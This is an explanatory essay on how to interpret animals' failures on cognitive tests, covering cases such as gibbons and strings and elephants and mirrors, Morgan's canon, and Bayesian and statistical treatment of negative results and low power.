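# What an animal's failure on a test shows about its mind, and the search for the limits of animal cognition

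## What a failed animal test is, and the argument about it

Comparative cognition is the study of how different species take in, process, store and act on information from their surroundings. Much of its evidence comes from tests that an animal can pass or fail, and researchers have long disagreed about what a failure means. In a much-repeated example, early experimenters gave gibbons a choice of strings, one of which was tied to food, and the gibbons did nothing. People took this as a sign of low intelligence, the primatologist Frans de Waal told Mirsky (2016) in *Different Minds*, a podcast interview. In 1967 Benjamin Beck raised the ends of the strings off the table. Gibbons' long hands are suited to swinging from branches but make it hard to pick a string off a flat surface. Once the gibbons could grasp the strings, they pulled in the food.

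*Cognitive Flexibility in Gibbons (Hylobatidae)*, a doctoral thesis (Cunningham, 2006), describes how Beck gave four gibbons string problems of increasing difficulty. The simplest took them about nine seconds on average. The hardest, in which the string ran round a peg so that the food moved away before it came closer, took about 94 seconds. All four gibbons solved every problem, except for one gibbon that never mastered a problem of medium difficulty. Beck thought they did at least as well as the chimpanzees in Wolfgang Köhler's experiments.

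Retellings make this result look slightly clearer than it is. Cunningham describes no trial in which these same four gibbons faced flat strings, so the comparison is between different animals in different studies. All four also pulled a string that was not attached to the food. Beck attributed this to an interest in string, but Cunningham points out that they may not have understood the connection between the string and the food. The case is therefore good evidence that the gibbons' hands affected their results, but weaker evidence that gibbons understand how strings work.

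### What a test consists of

String pulling is one of the most common tests of animal cognition. In *The string-pulling paradigm in comparative psychology*, Jacobs and Osvath (2015) count more than 160 species of birds and mammals in over 200 studies. Like most such tests, it has subjects (often only a few), trials, a criterion that separates passing from failing, and controls, which are extra conditions for ruling out other explanations.

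A small 2002 experiment by Inoue and Inoue, which Cunningham also describes, illustrates all of these. The only subject, a young gibbon, faced two rakes, only one of which would bring in food. It chose that one on every trial without training. The experimenters then put food in front of both rakes and added a hole on one side, where pulling the rake would lose the food. The gibbon chose the safe side on 26 of 32 trials. The criterion was doing better than chance, and an animal picking rakes at random would score 26 or more only about three times in 10,000. But the gibbon might just have learned to prefer the unbroken surface, so the last condition had a hole on both sides, with the food in front of one hole and behind the other. The gibbon chose correctly on 20 of 24 trials. Even then, it may have been following a cruder rule, such as avoiding any rake with an obstacle in its path.

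The two-hole condition guards against an animal that passes without understanding. The opening condition, which has no hole, helps rule out other reasons for a failure. Researchers call such a condition a positive control, which shows that the subject perceives, wants and understands what the test requires. If the gibbon had gone on to fail with the holes, poor eyesight, a lack of appetite or clumsy hands would have been unlikely explanations.

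A *capacity* is what a subject is able to do in suitable conditions (many authors say "competence"). A gibbon that can remember for 20 seconds where food is has that capacity even while it is asleep. *Performance* is what the subject actually does on a given test. In 1962, Gershon Berkson made four gibbons wait 20 seconds before choosing. They chose correctly 80% of the time for raisins and less than half the time for celery, though their memories were presumably the same in both cases. A *task demand* is anything a test requires for success other than the capacity it is supposed to measure, such as picking a string off a flat table. A *negative result* is an outcome that gives no sign of the capacity, such as the gibbon leaving the strings where they are.

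A *false negative* is a negative result from a subject that has the capacity being tested. De Waal gave Mirsky a near-example from a test in which animals had to tell objects apart by touch. Two young chimpanzees did 10 or 20 trials perfectly and then wanted to play, while monkeys worked steadily through 100 or 200. The chimpanzees ended with the lower score, and anyone who saw only the totals would have thought them worse at the task, but their perfect early trials show that they could do it. De Waal's explanation is that they were too intelligent to keep at it, but that is a guess.

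Statistics can also produce false negatives, where an experiment fails to detect a real difference between groups or conditions. Farrar et al. (2023), in *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, warn that small samples and few trials make this a particular danger in animal research. They reviewed 283 articles that based negative claims on non-significant results. Forty-four stated such a claim in the title, which is the part most readers remember, and 37 of those (84%) presented it as the absence of an effect. One title said that marmosets evaluate how people behave towards one another and that Japanese monkeys do not. The results sections were more careful, and 52% used the formally correct wording, that the researchers had found no *significant* difference. Farrar et al. allow that some of this is loose phrasing by researchers who know better.

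### The argument from false negatives

The case for distrusting failures can be put in four steps.

1. An animal's performance depends on the capacity under test, and also on perception, motivation, understanding of the procedure, movement and past experience.
2. Humans design the tests, and often nobody checks those other factors.
3. So animals that have the capacity will often fail.
4. So a failure is weak evidence that the capacity is missing.

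Almost everyone agrees that an animal's performance on a test has many causes. For example, de Waal says that elephants tend to refuse to pick up a stick with the trunk to reach food because they also need the trunk to smell the food. But they will push a box under food that hangs too high and stand on it. An experimenter who offered only sticks would have concluded that elephants cannot use tools.

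One problem with these tests is that humans design them around what comes naturally to humans. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, discuss the many experiments in which a person points to hidden food and the animal has to follow the gesture. Apes mostly do badly at this unless they have lived closely with people. Bräuer and colleagues find that unsurprising. Humans are not part of an ape's natural world, and wild apes rarely inform one another about outside events and compete for food, so an ape has little reason to expect anyone to show it where food is. This criticism differs somewhat from the one about gibbons and string, because the negative result may be correct and the ape may really not understand pointing. The mistake would be to conclude from this how well apes understand others in general.

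There is most room for disagreement about how often failures are false negatives. The gibbon and elephant cases show that false negatives happen, but not how often, because people retell the failures that somebody later overturned and forget the ones that stood. Counting published studies wouldn't settle the question either, because an unknown number of failures, true and false, are never published. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* reports a survey of 210 researchers whose median estimate was that 80% of their studies had been or would be published. Of those researchers, 29 gave negative or uninteresting results as a reason for leaving work unpublished.

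If a researcher can blame every failure on the test, no result could ever count against the capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes something like this in the long debate over whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others. Some researchers put negative results down to unnatural or badly designed experiments, and proposed better ones. They may well have been right, but when the data conflict it is hard to say whether to give up the hypothesis or the experiment. Beck's explanation of the gibbons' failure was good because it made a prediction that could have turned out wrong, that the animals would pull the strings if they were raised. Suggesting that an animal wasn't motivated is worth little until someone tests the idea by offering a better reward, as Berkson did.

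The four steps also don't show that a success is strong evidence. An animal can pass without the capacity, by luck or by a shortcut like avoiding obstacles. How much a failure should change our view depends on how often animals with the capacity fail compared with animals that lack it.

### Anthropomorphism and anthropodenial

People who interpret these tests can err in two directions. One is *anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human qualities to other animals, usually with the implication that the attribution is unjustified. People describe even geometric shapes in human terms. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, nearly everyone who watched a film of moving shapes described them as chasing or fighting each other, or in similar terms. *Are we in anthropodenial?* (de Waal, 1997) gives the example of a rhesus monkey that seems to be grinning with delight but is baring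 its teeth because something has intimidated it.

De Waal coined the word in that title for the opposite mistake, "a blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals", or to the animal-like characteristics of humans. His main example is Binti Jua, a gorilla at Brookfield Zoo near Chicago, who in 1996 picked up a three-year-old boy who had fallen into the enclosure, cradled him and carried him to a door. People had reared Binti and used a stuffed toy to train her in mothering, and some scientists suggested that she was suffering from a confused maternal instinct. De Waal replies that nobody looks for that sort of explanation when a person rescues a dog, even if the person grew up around a kennel.

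Anthropodenial is easy to confuse with a false negative, but it is a habit of judgement rather than something that happens in a test. It can persist after a positive result, as it arguably did with Binti. The two are connected because someone already inclined to anthropodenial has no reason to ask whether a failed test was fair.

De Waal writes that there is "no simple answer" to whether we should risk overestimating animals or underestimating them. For much of the field's history, comparative psychologists have acted as though the question had a simple answer.

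### Morgan's canon

The rule behind that attitude comes from Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936), a British polymath who, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, wanted to make the study of animal minds rigorous. Under Morgan's canon, one should never credit an action to a higher mental faculty if one lower on the psychological scale could account for it. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, dates the first version to 1892 and the famous one to 1894, and thinks it may be the most misrepresented statement in the history of the field.

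The "lower" explanation is usually associative learning, in which an animal comes to connect one event with another, as Pavlov's dogs connected a bell with food, or repeats actions that have brought rewards. Suppose a crow passes two tests of causal reasoning and fails two others. A researcher who follows the canon asks whether associative learning could have produced the passes. With some ingenuity the answer is nearly always yes, so the researcher stops counting the passes as evidence of causal reasoning. The researcher doesn't examine the failures in the same way, because the canon is a rule only for interpreting what animals do, not what they fail to do. The mixed results are then treated as evidence that the crow lacks causal reasoning.

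Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, describe this as a difference in the burden of proof. When two explanations fit the behaviour equally well, researchers demand more evidence for the "complex" one, purely because it is supposed to be complex. Mikhalevich and colleagues think this preference for the simpler explanation is unwarranted. They doubt that anyone can say what makes planning, for example, more complex than the alternatives, and they would rather use evidence about a species' evolution and ecology to help choose between explanations.

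The main objection from philosophers, including Elliott Sober and Simon Fitzpatrick, is similar. They argue that there are several kinds of simplicity, and that these conflict. Explaining Binti's behaviour without sympathy attributes fewer mental states to the gorilla, but it also requires gorillas and humans, who are close relatives, to do similar things for quite different reasons. De Waal argues that this is the less economical assumption because the two lineages separated so recently. Which kind of simplicity should take priority depends on background knowledge about the case, which a rule that always favours the lower faculty ignores.

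The canon has a better defence, which is closer to what Morgan had in mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Morgan explicitly rejected simplicity as a way of choosing between explanations. Morgan argued instead that higher faculties evolve from lower ones, so they should be rarer in nature, and an interpreter should take that into account. Morgan also thought that people have to start from themselves when they interpret animals. *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* compares their position to that of a chronometer that has to understand other timepieces in terms of its own mechanism. If that is right, some protection against anthropomorphism seems sensible.

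On this reading, the canon is a claim about what to expect before any test, and it may be a fair one for many capacities and species. But it does not make a failed test more informative. If causal reasoning is rare, a researcher should start out doubting that the crow has it, and the two failures should add to that doubt only as much as the quality of the tests allows.

It is also debatable whether researchers should start from doubt. They often call the sceptical explanation the "null hypothesis", a term from statistics for the assumption that is kept until the data give reason to reject it. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss object that sceptics must justify treating their own view as the default. In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail chose a different null hypothesis, that non-human vertebrates do not differ from one another in intelligence, and left it to others to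 find a failure that would refute it.

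## How much a failed test should change belief

A failed test could refute a claim like Macphail's only if it were strong evidence that the animal lacks a capacity. We can use probability theory to calculate how much a failure should lower our belief in the capacity from three numbers: how probable the capacity seemed before the test, how often animals that have it pass, and how often animals that lack it pass anyway. Nobody knows these numbers exactly for most animal tests, but we can use even rough estimates to tell which failures matter.

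### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule describes how far new evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, and a probability of 0.8 to odds of 4. In this form the rule is:

odds of the capacity after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

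The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result if the animal has the capacity, divided by its probability if the animal doesn't. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the animal has the capacity, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

The ratio depends on two properties of the test. Its *sensitivity* is the probability that a subject with the capacity passes. Its *false-positive rate* is the probability that a subject without the capacity passes anyway. So:

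- likelihood ratio of a pass = sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate
- likelihood ratio of a failure = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate)

### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

Schweinfurth and Frommen (2024) begin *Beyond the null*, an article about negative findings in animal research, with the line "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which they credit to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Douglas Altman and Martin Bland used it as the title of a 1995 medical paper, and *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) calls it a mantra among statisticians. The line is a sensible warning against reading too much into a failure, but it is usually false if taken literally.

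If a pass would raise a researcher's belief that an animal has an ability, a failure must lower it. The belief before the test has to be the average of what it would be after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is. Otherwise the researcher could predict which way the belief would move, and should have moved it already. An essay on Read the Sequences, an online collection about reasoning, gives this argument and adds that the drop may be very small when the evidence was unlikely to turn up even if the belief were true. It uses gaps in the fossil record as an example.

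The slogan is literally true only when animals with the capacity pass the test no more often than animals without it. If no gibbon could pick up a string lying flat on a table, the gibbons' failure to pull the strings had a likelihood ratio of 1, and the early experimenters learned nothing from it about intelligence.

Not everyone thinks probability is the right way to judge a failed test. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, objects to the view that missing evidence counts only when people had strong reason to expect it. Researchers who study the distant past rarely have strong reason to expect any particular trace, yet they still argue from missing ones. In Brewer's view, these arguments are useful because they prompt people to investigate the surrounding assumptions. That fits the gibbons, since the early failures were useful if they led someone to think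 about the animals' hands. But it is a weak objection to the calculation, which requires only that the evidence be more likely with the capacity than without it. A failure can also justify another experiment without justifying any particular belief.

### A worked example

Suppose a crow takes a test of causal reasoning. Even if it has the capacity, it also has to see the parts of the apparatus that matter, want the reward, understand the procedure and manage the movements. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.95, each given that the earlier steps went well. None of these is very low, but multiplied together they give a sensitivity of about 0.48, so a crow that can reason about causes would fail slightly more often than it passed.

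Suppose also that crows without the capacity pass 5% of the time, and that the researcher starts with a belief of 0.5. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.48 ÷ 0.05, or 9.6, which raises the belief to 0.91. A failure has a ratio of 0.52 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.55, which lowers it only to 0.35.

A failure should change the researcher's belief less than a pass would, because a failure was likely whether or not the animal had the capacity. Starting from a belief of 0.5, the researcher should expect a failure about 74% of the time. A result that common can't move the belief far, because the beliefs after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is, must average 0.5. In general, a failure is weaker evidence than a pass whenever animals with the capacity fail more often than animals without it pass by luck. Here those rates are 52% and 5%.

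Changing the test changes these figures a good deal:

| Version of the test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| With good positive controls | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| With an easy shortcut | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| With both | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.11 |

In the second row, positive controls justify putting each of the four chances at 0.98, so a failure is nearly as informative as a pass. Schweinfurth and Frommen give the real example of a study that tested whether magpies are attracted to shiny objects. The birds showed no attraction, but they readily took food lying next to the objects, so they had noticed what was there and were willing to come close.

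In the third row, the test has a shortcut like the one in the gibbon's rake problem, so neither a pass nor a failure provides more than a little evidence. In the last row, a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass, because almost any animal with the capacity would pass, and so would many without it. This is unusual in animal research but possible.

The false-positive rate also matters a great deal for mixed results. The crow from the discussion of Morgan's canon passes two tests of causal reasoning and fails two others. If all four tests are like the one in the first row, and independent of one another, the crow's record raises a belief of 0.5 to about 0.97. If they are like the one in the third row, the belief rises only to 0.52. A sceptic who discounts the passes is in effect claiming that the false-positive rate is high. That may well be right, but it needs evidence, and a high false-positive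 rate also makes the failures weaker evidence.

People who start with different beliefs will still differ after seeing the same result. Someone who agrees with Morgan that higher faculties are rare might start at a probability of 0.1. Under the first row's numbers, a failure lowers that to about 0.06 and a pass raises it to about 0.52. Someone who starts at 0.9 is still at 0.83 after a failure. The failure multiplies both people's odds by 0.55, so they can agree on how strong the evidence is while disagreeing about whether the crow has the ability.

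The main difficulty is estimating the test's sensitivity. Doctors can estimate the sensitivity of a medical test by giving it to patients who are known from other evidence to have the disease. Comparative psychologists seldom have a group of crows already known to reason about causes. They can try the test on human adults or on a species that has shown the capacity in some other way, but those subjects may differ from crows in what they see, want and understand. A researcher who can say only that the sensitivity is between 0.2 and 0.8 should, after a failure, put the probability that the animal has the capacity between 0.46 and 0.17. That range is wide, but even its lower end is too high to treat the failure as decisive.

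### Several failures in a row

Researchers often say that an animal or species has failed "repeatedly". Repeated failures are stronger evidence than a single failure if they are independent. Three independent failures on the first version of the test would each multiply the odds by 0.55, lowering a belief of 0.5 to 0.14.

Independence here means that, for a crow with the capacity, failing one test makes it no more likely to fail the next. That is a lot to ask. Suppose the crow didn't want the reward, and all three tests used the same reward. Whatever stopped it the first time would stop it every time, so the later failures add nothing and the belief stays near 0.35. (Strictly, it creeps up to 0.38, because a crow without the capacity has had two more chances of a lucky pass and hasn't taken them.)

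Most real cases probably lie in between. If the three tests share only a confusing procedure, while the crow's eyesight, appetite and movements vary independently from test to test, the belief falls to about 0.27. Three failures of this kind therefore lower the belief more than one failure does, but much less than three independent failures would. A researcher who wants later tests to add evidence should change whatever the earlier ones had in common, since repeating the same test on the same animals mostly confirms that they fail that test.

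Negative results across a whole literature can share a cause. According to Schweinfurth and Frommen, years of negative results on chimpanzees' understanding of other minds came from tests with a cooperative setting, and a competitive setting gave different results. Repeated failures can also come from testing the same animals. Apes and other long-lived animals often take part in one study after another, so ten papers may describe the same few individuals, with the same rearing and the same habits around experimenters.

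Unpublished failures cause the opposite problem. Suppose 20 independent teams run the first version of the test, one gets a pass, and only that team publishes. Readers will raise their probability from 0.5 to 0.91. If they had also seen the 19 failures, they would have ended up at about 0.0001, because weak evidence adds up when there is enough of it and the pieces are independent.

Schweinfurth and Frommen propose that peer-reviewed journals publish only those negative findings that come with evidence that they are likely to be true, and that the rest go to specialised journals or online platforms. They argue that a badly run study can fail for so many reasons that nobody learns anything from it, and that false negatives do real damage. This is a fair criticism of studies with almost no sensitivity. But the 19 failures above are individually unconvincing, and judging them one at a time might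 keep all of them out of the main journals. It would be safer to publish them where people who pool results will look, with enough detail to judge how sensitive each study was.

### Too few trials

We have assumed so far that a crow with the capacity always passes if it clears all four obstacles. But real animals make mistakes, so an experiment has to distinguish an animal that is usually right from one that is guessing.

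Suppose a test has 12 trials, each with two options, and an animal must get 10 right to pass. An animal that guesses will pass about 2% of the time. Ten seems a reasonable criterion, because guessers would reach 9 about 7% of the time, more than the customary 5%. But an animal that understands the problem well enough to be right on 70% of trials will pass only about 25% of the time. A failure should therefore lower a belief of 0.5 that the animal understands the problem to just 0.43. If the animal also faces the four obstacles above, its chance of passing is about one in eight, and a failure lowers the belief to 0.47.

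Statisticians call the 25% the *power* of the test, the probability of detecting an effect of a particular size if it exists. Power depends on that size, so an animal that was right 95% of the time would be easy to detect even with 12 trials. The usual way to increase power is to run more trials. If passing requires at least 32 correct answers in 50 trials, guessers pass about 3% of the time and the animal that is right 70% of the time passes about 86% of the time. A failure then lowers the belief from 0.5 to about 0.13.

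Another remedy is to lower the criterion. If nine correct is enough, the 70% animal passes about half the time, but more guessers pass too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument from philosophers of science that the right balance depends partly on which mistake does more harm. Jonathan Birch has applied this to animal welfare, where missing a sign of suffering may be worse than imagining one. Schweinfurth and Frommen mention a related worry, that studies of how badly events such as live transport affect animals are often too small to detect the harm. These concerns are good reasons to act cautiously on a negative result, but they don't make the capacity any more or less probable.

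In *Replications in Comparative Cognition*, Farrar, Boeckle and Clayton (2020) use an experiment on rooks, relatives of crows, to show how much the number of trials matters. Seven rooks had looked about 200 milliseconds longer at pictures of physically impossible events than at pictures of possible ones. The average looking time was roughly a second. The researchers simulated thousands of similar experiments with seven birds, varying the number of trials and the size of the effect. With one trial per condition, the experiment had low power for every effect size they tried. If the true difference was 50 milliseconds, 32% of the single-trial experiments found a difference in the wrong direction. Five trials were enough to detect a difference of 200 milliseconds nearly every time, but detected a difference of 100 milliseconds only about half the time. A hundred trials reliably detected every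 size of difference they tried.

Some experiments can't be run for a hundred trials. In some memory tests, the researcher removes the food before the animal searches so that smell can't guide it, and after a few rounds the animal learns that there is nothing to find. Using more animals is often no easier. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review of tests of whether animals can hold back an impulsive response, found a median sample of 12 animals overall, but only seven for great apes and seven for corvids and parrots. Claims about the limits of the cleverest species therefore tend to be based on fewer animals than claims about other species.

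Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues, in *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, estimated statistical power across the field. They took 28 papers that each pooled many studies of learning, memory or decision-making, used the pooled average as the best guess at the true effect, and calculated how often the original studies would have detected an effect of that size. The average was 17%, or 9% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They quote corrected figures of 15% for ecology and evolution and 36% for psychology.

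At a power of 9% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a negative result lowers a belief of 0.5 to 0.49. A positive result raises it only to 0.64, so the low power of these studies doesn't justify trusting successes while distrusting failures. If a true effect is close to zero, the power to detect it will be low however good the study is, and some of the effects that researchers look for presumably don't exist. The averages also don't show the differences within the field, parts of which give animals hundreds of trials at a touchscreen. Even so, average power is low enough that a reader should check a study's power before drawing conclusions from a negative result.

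Low power also makes failed replications hard to interpret. Farrar and colleagues simulated 40,000 studies that each compared two groups of ten animals. Three-quarters of the studies had a real effect, with a power of 80%, 50% or 20%, and the other quarter had none. Farrar and colleagues took the 15,471 studies with positive results and calculated that 60% of exact replications would succeed. Only about 500 of the positive results were false, so more than nine in ten of the failed replications would be false negatives. They warn against applying these figures to the real field, because nobody knows its mix of studies. But the simulation shows that a failed replication can be poor evidence against the original claim even when nobody has done anything wrong.

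### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Researchers usually decide whether an animal has passed by calculating a *p*-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, a result is significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. A *p*-value above 0.05 means that guessing could fairly easily have produced the result, but not that guessing is a better explanation than the alternative, because the calculation doesn't include the alternative.

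Suppose an animal gets eight right in the 12-trial test. It has failed, with a *p*-value of about 0.19. But a score of exactly eight is 1.9 times as probable from an animal that is right 70% of the time as from one that is guessing, so the failure is weak evidence *for* the capacity. Recording only "pass" or "fail" loses this evidence.

The 1.9 is a *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the likelihoods of the actual data under two precise hypotheses. Researchers who want to know whether a capacity is absent usually invert it, so that numbers above 1 favour guessing. If the animal gets six out of 12, exactly the score expected by chance, the factor is about 2.8 in favour of guessing. By the usual convention, which *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* (Dienes, 2014) also follows, a factor between 1/3 and 3 means that the data are too insensitive to decide. So even a score exactly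 at chance isn't convincing evidence of guessing when there are only 12 trials. A score of 25 out of 50 gives a factor of about 78, which is very strong evidence of guessing.

A Bayes factor depends on how the researcher expects a capable animal to perform. If capable animals should be right 90% of the time, a score of six out of 12 favours guessing by about 460 to 1. If they should be right only 60% of the time, the same score favours guessing by about 1.3 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Researchers usually specify a spread of plausible effects, and Pawel and colleagues advise them to fix it before collecting the data and to report how much the Bayes factor changes under other choices. This dependence comes from the question itself, because nobody can say how strongly a score counts against causal reasoning without some idea of how an animal with causal reasoning would score.

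In an *equivalence test*, the researcher first chooses a margin, a range around chance within which any effect would be too small to matter, and then checks whether the data rule out everything outside it. A common way to do this is to calculate a 90% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, and check that all of it lies inside the margin. Suppose the margin runs from 35% to 65% correct. An animal that gets 25 out of 50 has an interval of roughly 38% to 62%, so the researcher can conclude that it performs about as well as a guesser. An animal that gets six out of 12 also scores exactly half, but its interval is roughly 25% to 75%, so the result is inconclusive.

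The two methods can disagree because a Bayes factor usually tests whether an effect is exactly zero, while an equivalence test checks whether it is close enough to zero. Pawel and colleagues examined one set of cancer experiments with samples so large that the data were incompatible with an effect of exactly zero but compatible with a negligible one. In research on animal minds, it often makes more sense to test whether an effect is close to zero. A bird that is right 51% of the time over many thousands of trials is not just guessing, but few people would credit it with causal reasoning for that.

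Pawel and colleagues also applied both methods to 15 effects from a large project that repeated experiments in cancer biology. The original studies had treated all 15 effects as absent. The project counted a repeat as a success if both studies were non-significant, and 11 of the 15 met that rule. Only four passed an equivalence test with a generous margin, and only one had a Bayes factor above 3 in both studies. As Pawel and colleagues point out, anyone can satisfy the project's rule by using a very small sample. If two animals each failed a test of four trials, the rule would count the second failure as replicating the absence of the ability, even though so few trials could easily miss it.

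Calculating power from the observed effect doesn't solve the problem. *Variability in cognitive strategies in a numerical discrimination task*, a study of whether day-old chicks distinguish between numbers of objects, reports power of 0.39, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.06 for its four groups, calculated from the observed preferences. The researchers suggest that power was low because the preferences were so close to chance, and that the negative results may therefore be true negatives, though they rightly add that such calculations need caution. Power calculated this way will be low whenever the observed effect is small compared with the noise, whether the chicks really have no preference or the study happened to miss one. It would be more useful to calculate how likely the study was to detect the smallest preference that would have mattered.

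### How researchers report their negative results

Some animal researchers already use equivalence tests and Bayes factors. *The Origins of Individual Differences in How Learning Is Expressed in Rats*, for example, adds Bayes factors to its ordinary tests because the absence of a relationship would have been as interesting as its presence. But the survey by Farrar et al., which found flat claims of no effect in 84% of the relevant titles, suggests that many researchers report non-significant results without such analyses.

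The survey's articles came from 20 sources, most of them journals of animal behaviour, cognition and welfare. Nine coders worked backwards from March 2021, aiming to find 15 suitable articles in each source. They sorted the articles' wording into categories, and a second coder checked every article. They counted "X did not perform significantly above chance" as correct, but "X performed at chance levels" as a claim of no effect, because a score can differ from chance without the difference being significant.

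Of 278 negative claims in the abstracts, 174 (63%) took the "no effect" form and 71 (26%) were formally correct. Fewer than 5% of the articles discussed the size of the effect, which readers need to tell a precise result near zero from an imprecise one. Of 119 results that the researchers worded correctly in the results section, 67 became "no effect" in the abstract. Farrar et al. suggest word limits and the rewards for bold claims as possible reasons for this change.

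Farrar et al. applied a strict standard, counting even "we found no evidence of an effect" as an error. The researchers whose papers they reviewed were more careful in their wider conclusions, qualifying 45 of 63 with words like "suggest". But Farrar et al. note that such words don't show how weak the evidence is, and that researchers may use them just as often for positive findings.

The *p*-values are harder to attribute to loose phrasing. If none of the effects had existed, the 198 non-significant *p*-values that Farrar et al. collected should have been spread evenly between 0.05 and 1. Instead, too many were below 0.3, as you would expect if some of the studies had missed real effects because of low power. Too many were also very close to 1, probably because of statistical corrections or quirks of tests on small samples. So some of these negative claims are probably false, but we can't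 tell which ones from this pattern.

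## Whether the animal could perceive the task and wanted to solve it

To solve the task in the worked example, the crow had to, among other things, see the parts of the apparatus that matter and want the reward. These two requirements are probably the easiest to investigate, because an experimenter can change the stimulus or the reward without changing the problem.

*Sensory access* is an animal's ability to perceive the information it needs to solve a task. *Motivation* is how much the animal wants the reward for solving the task, compared with whatever else it could be doing. An animal can lack either one and still have the capacity being tested.

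Experimenters easily overlook whether an animal can perceive a task because they check the apparatus with their own senses. Schweinfurth and Frommen give the example of fish that see ultraviolet light and use ultraviolet colours when they choose mates. Humans can't see these colours, and researchers tend to design experiments without ultraviolet light. A fish that ignores another fish's appearance under such lighting may do so because it can't see the ultraviolet colours.

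### Rats, odours and learning sets

In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys a long series of problems, each with a new pair of objects, only one of which brought a reward. A monkey can only guess on the first trial with a new pair, but the result shows which object brings the reward, so the monkey should stay with its choice if it was right and switch if it was wrong. An animal that has learned this rule ("win-stay, lose-shift") should be right on the second trial of every new problem. Psychologists call this ability a *learning set*, and some used it to rank species by intelligence.

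Rats did worse than rhesus monkeys and cats in figures that J. M. Warren published in 1965, which Reid (1992) quotes in *The Neurobiology of Olfactory Learning in the Rat*. The monkeys were right on almost 90% of second trials after about 400 problems, and the cats on almost 70% after 1,000. The rats barely beat the 50% expected from guessing, even after 1,200 problems.

Those problems were visual, and a rat's dominant sense is smell. In 1974 Slotnick and Katz gave rats pairs of odours instead, and the rats improved quickly from one problem to the next. *Effects of Differentially Reinforced Pre-Exposure on Simultaneous Odour Discrimination Learning* (Bell and Livesey, 1991) cites this work as showing that rats do far better on learning sets with odours than with visual cues. A later group claimed that rats could form a complete learning set after only three problems.

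Reid was sceptical, because rats might get faster simply by becoming calmer in the apparatus or dropping bad habits such as always going to the same side. The way to tell is to look at the second trial of each new problem, but Slotnick and Katz had reported only the percentage correct over 20 trials.

Reid also found a problem with the equipment. As a control, Reid tested rats with two identical odours, such as rum and rum, which they should have been unable to tell apart. In one pilot experiment, five of the 12 rats solved the control, although none of the laboratory staff who tried a similar test beat chance. The valves that delivered the odours were dirty, and the rats had apparently detected a cue in them that people couldn't. After Reid rebuilt the system so that odours bypassed the valves, trained rats fell to chance on the control.

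In the main experiment, one group of rats solved six different odour problems while another practised a single problem for the same number of trials. Both groups then faced the same new problem. Reid concluded that rats probably don't form learning sets of the kind seen in primates. The experiment was a reasonable test of the claim that a few problems are enough, but the monkeys had 400, and a rat that needed 50 to learn the rule would have counted as a failure.

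Slotnick returned to the question with Hanford and Hodos in *Can Rats Acquire an Olfactory Learning Set?* (2000). They trained some rats on many odour problems and gave others repeated sessions on just one. The first group came close to solving new problems without errors, while the second remained nearly perfect on its familiar problem but was at chance on the first trials with new odours. Both groups knew the apparatus well, so familiarity and the loss of bad habits can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that rats can learn a general rule from odours. If it is the same rule that the monkeys learned, the visual test had a sensitivity close to zero for rats, and their long record of failure on it was almost no evidence that they couldn't learn the rule.

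An animal may be able to tell two stimuli apart and still find them hard to work with, so the rats may not have struggled simply because they couldn't see the objects. In *A Comparison of Visual and Olfactory Stimuli in Reversal Learning with Pigeons*, pigeons learned to distinguish two odours as quickly as two lights. The experimenters then repeatedly swapped the correct and incorrect stimuli. Pigeons trained with lights got better at these reversals, but pigeons trained with odours did not. A researcher who used only odours would have underestimated the pigeons' capacity for reversal learning, even with a positive control showing that they could smell the difference.

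Testing a second sense can also make a failure more convincing. Thomas and Noble (1988) tested whether rats could learn the concept of oddity, which means choosing whichever item differs from the rest. The first trial with new items matters most, because the rat hasn't yet learned which item brings a reward and can only do better than chance by using the concept. On these trials, the rats stayed at chance with both visual stimuli and odours. Poor eyesight can't explain the failure with odours, so that result adds a good deal to the evidence from the visual test. The rats might still have learned the concept with more training or a different procedure.

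### Elephants and mirrors

Researchers often use a mirror to test whether an animal recognises itself. They put a mark on a part of its body that it can see only in the mirror, and watch whether it uses the reflection to touch the mark. In 1989 the psychologist Daniel Povinelli reported that two Asian elephants had failed this test. In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss tested three Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo, using a mirror about eight feet square that the animals could approach and touch. One of them, Happy, repeatedly touched a white cross above her eye, but the other two did not touch their marks.

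People often attribute these different results to mirror size. This is plausible, because an elephant that sees only part of itself in a small mirror, placed out of reach, has less chance to work out what it is looking at. Happy's success shows that at least one elephant can pass. But Povinelli's elephants could use their mirror to find hidden food, so they were getting some useful information from it. The samples were also tiny. If one elephant in three would pass with any mirror, two chosen at random would both fail 44% of the time. To find out whether size matters, someone would have to give the same elephants both mirrors, or test many more elephants with each.

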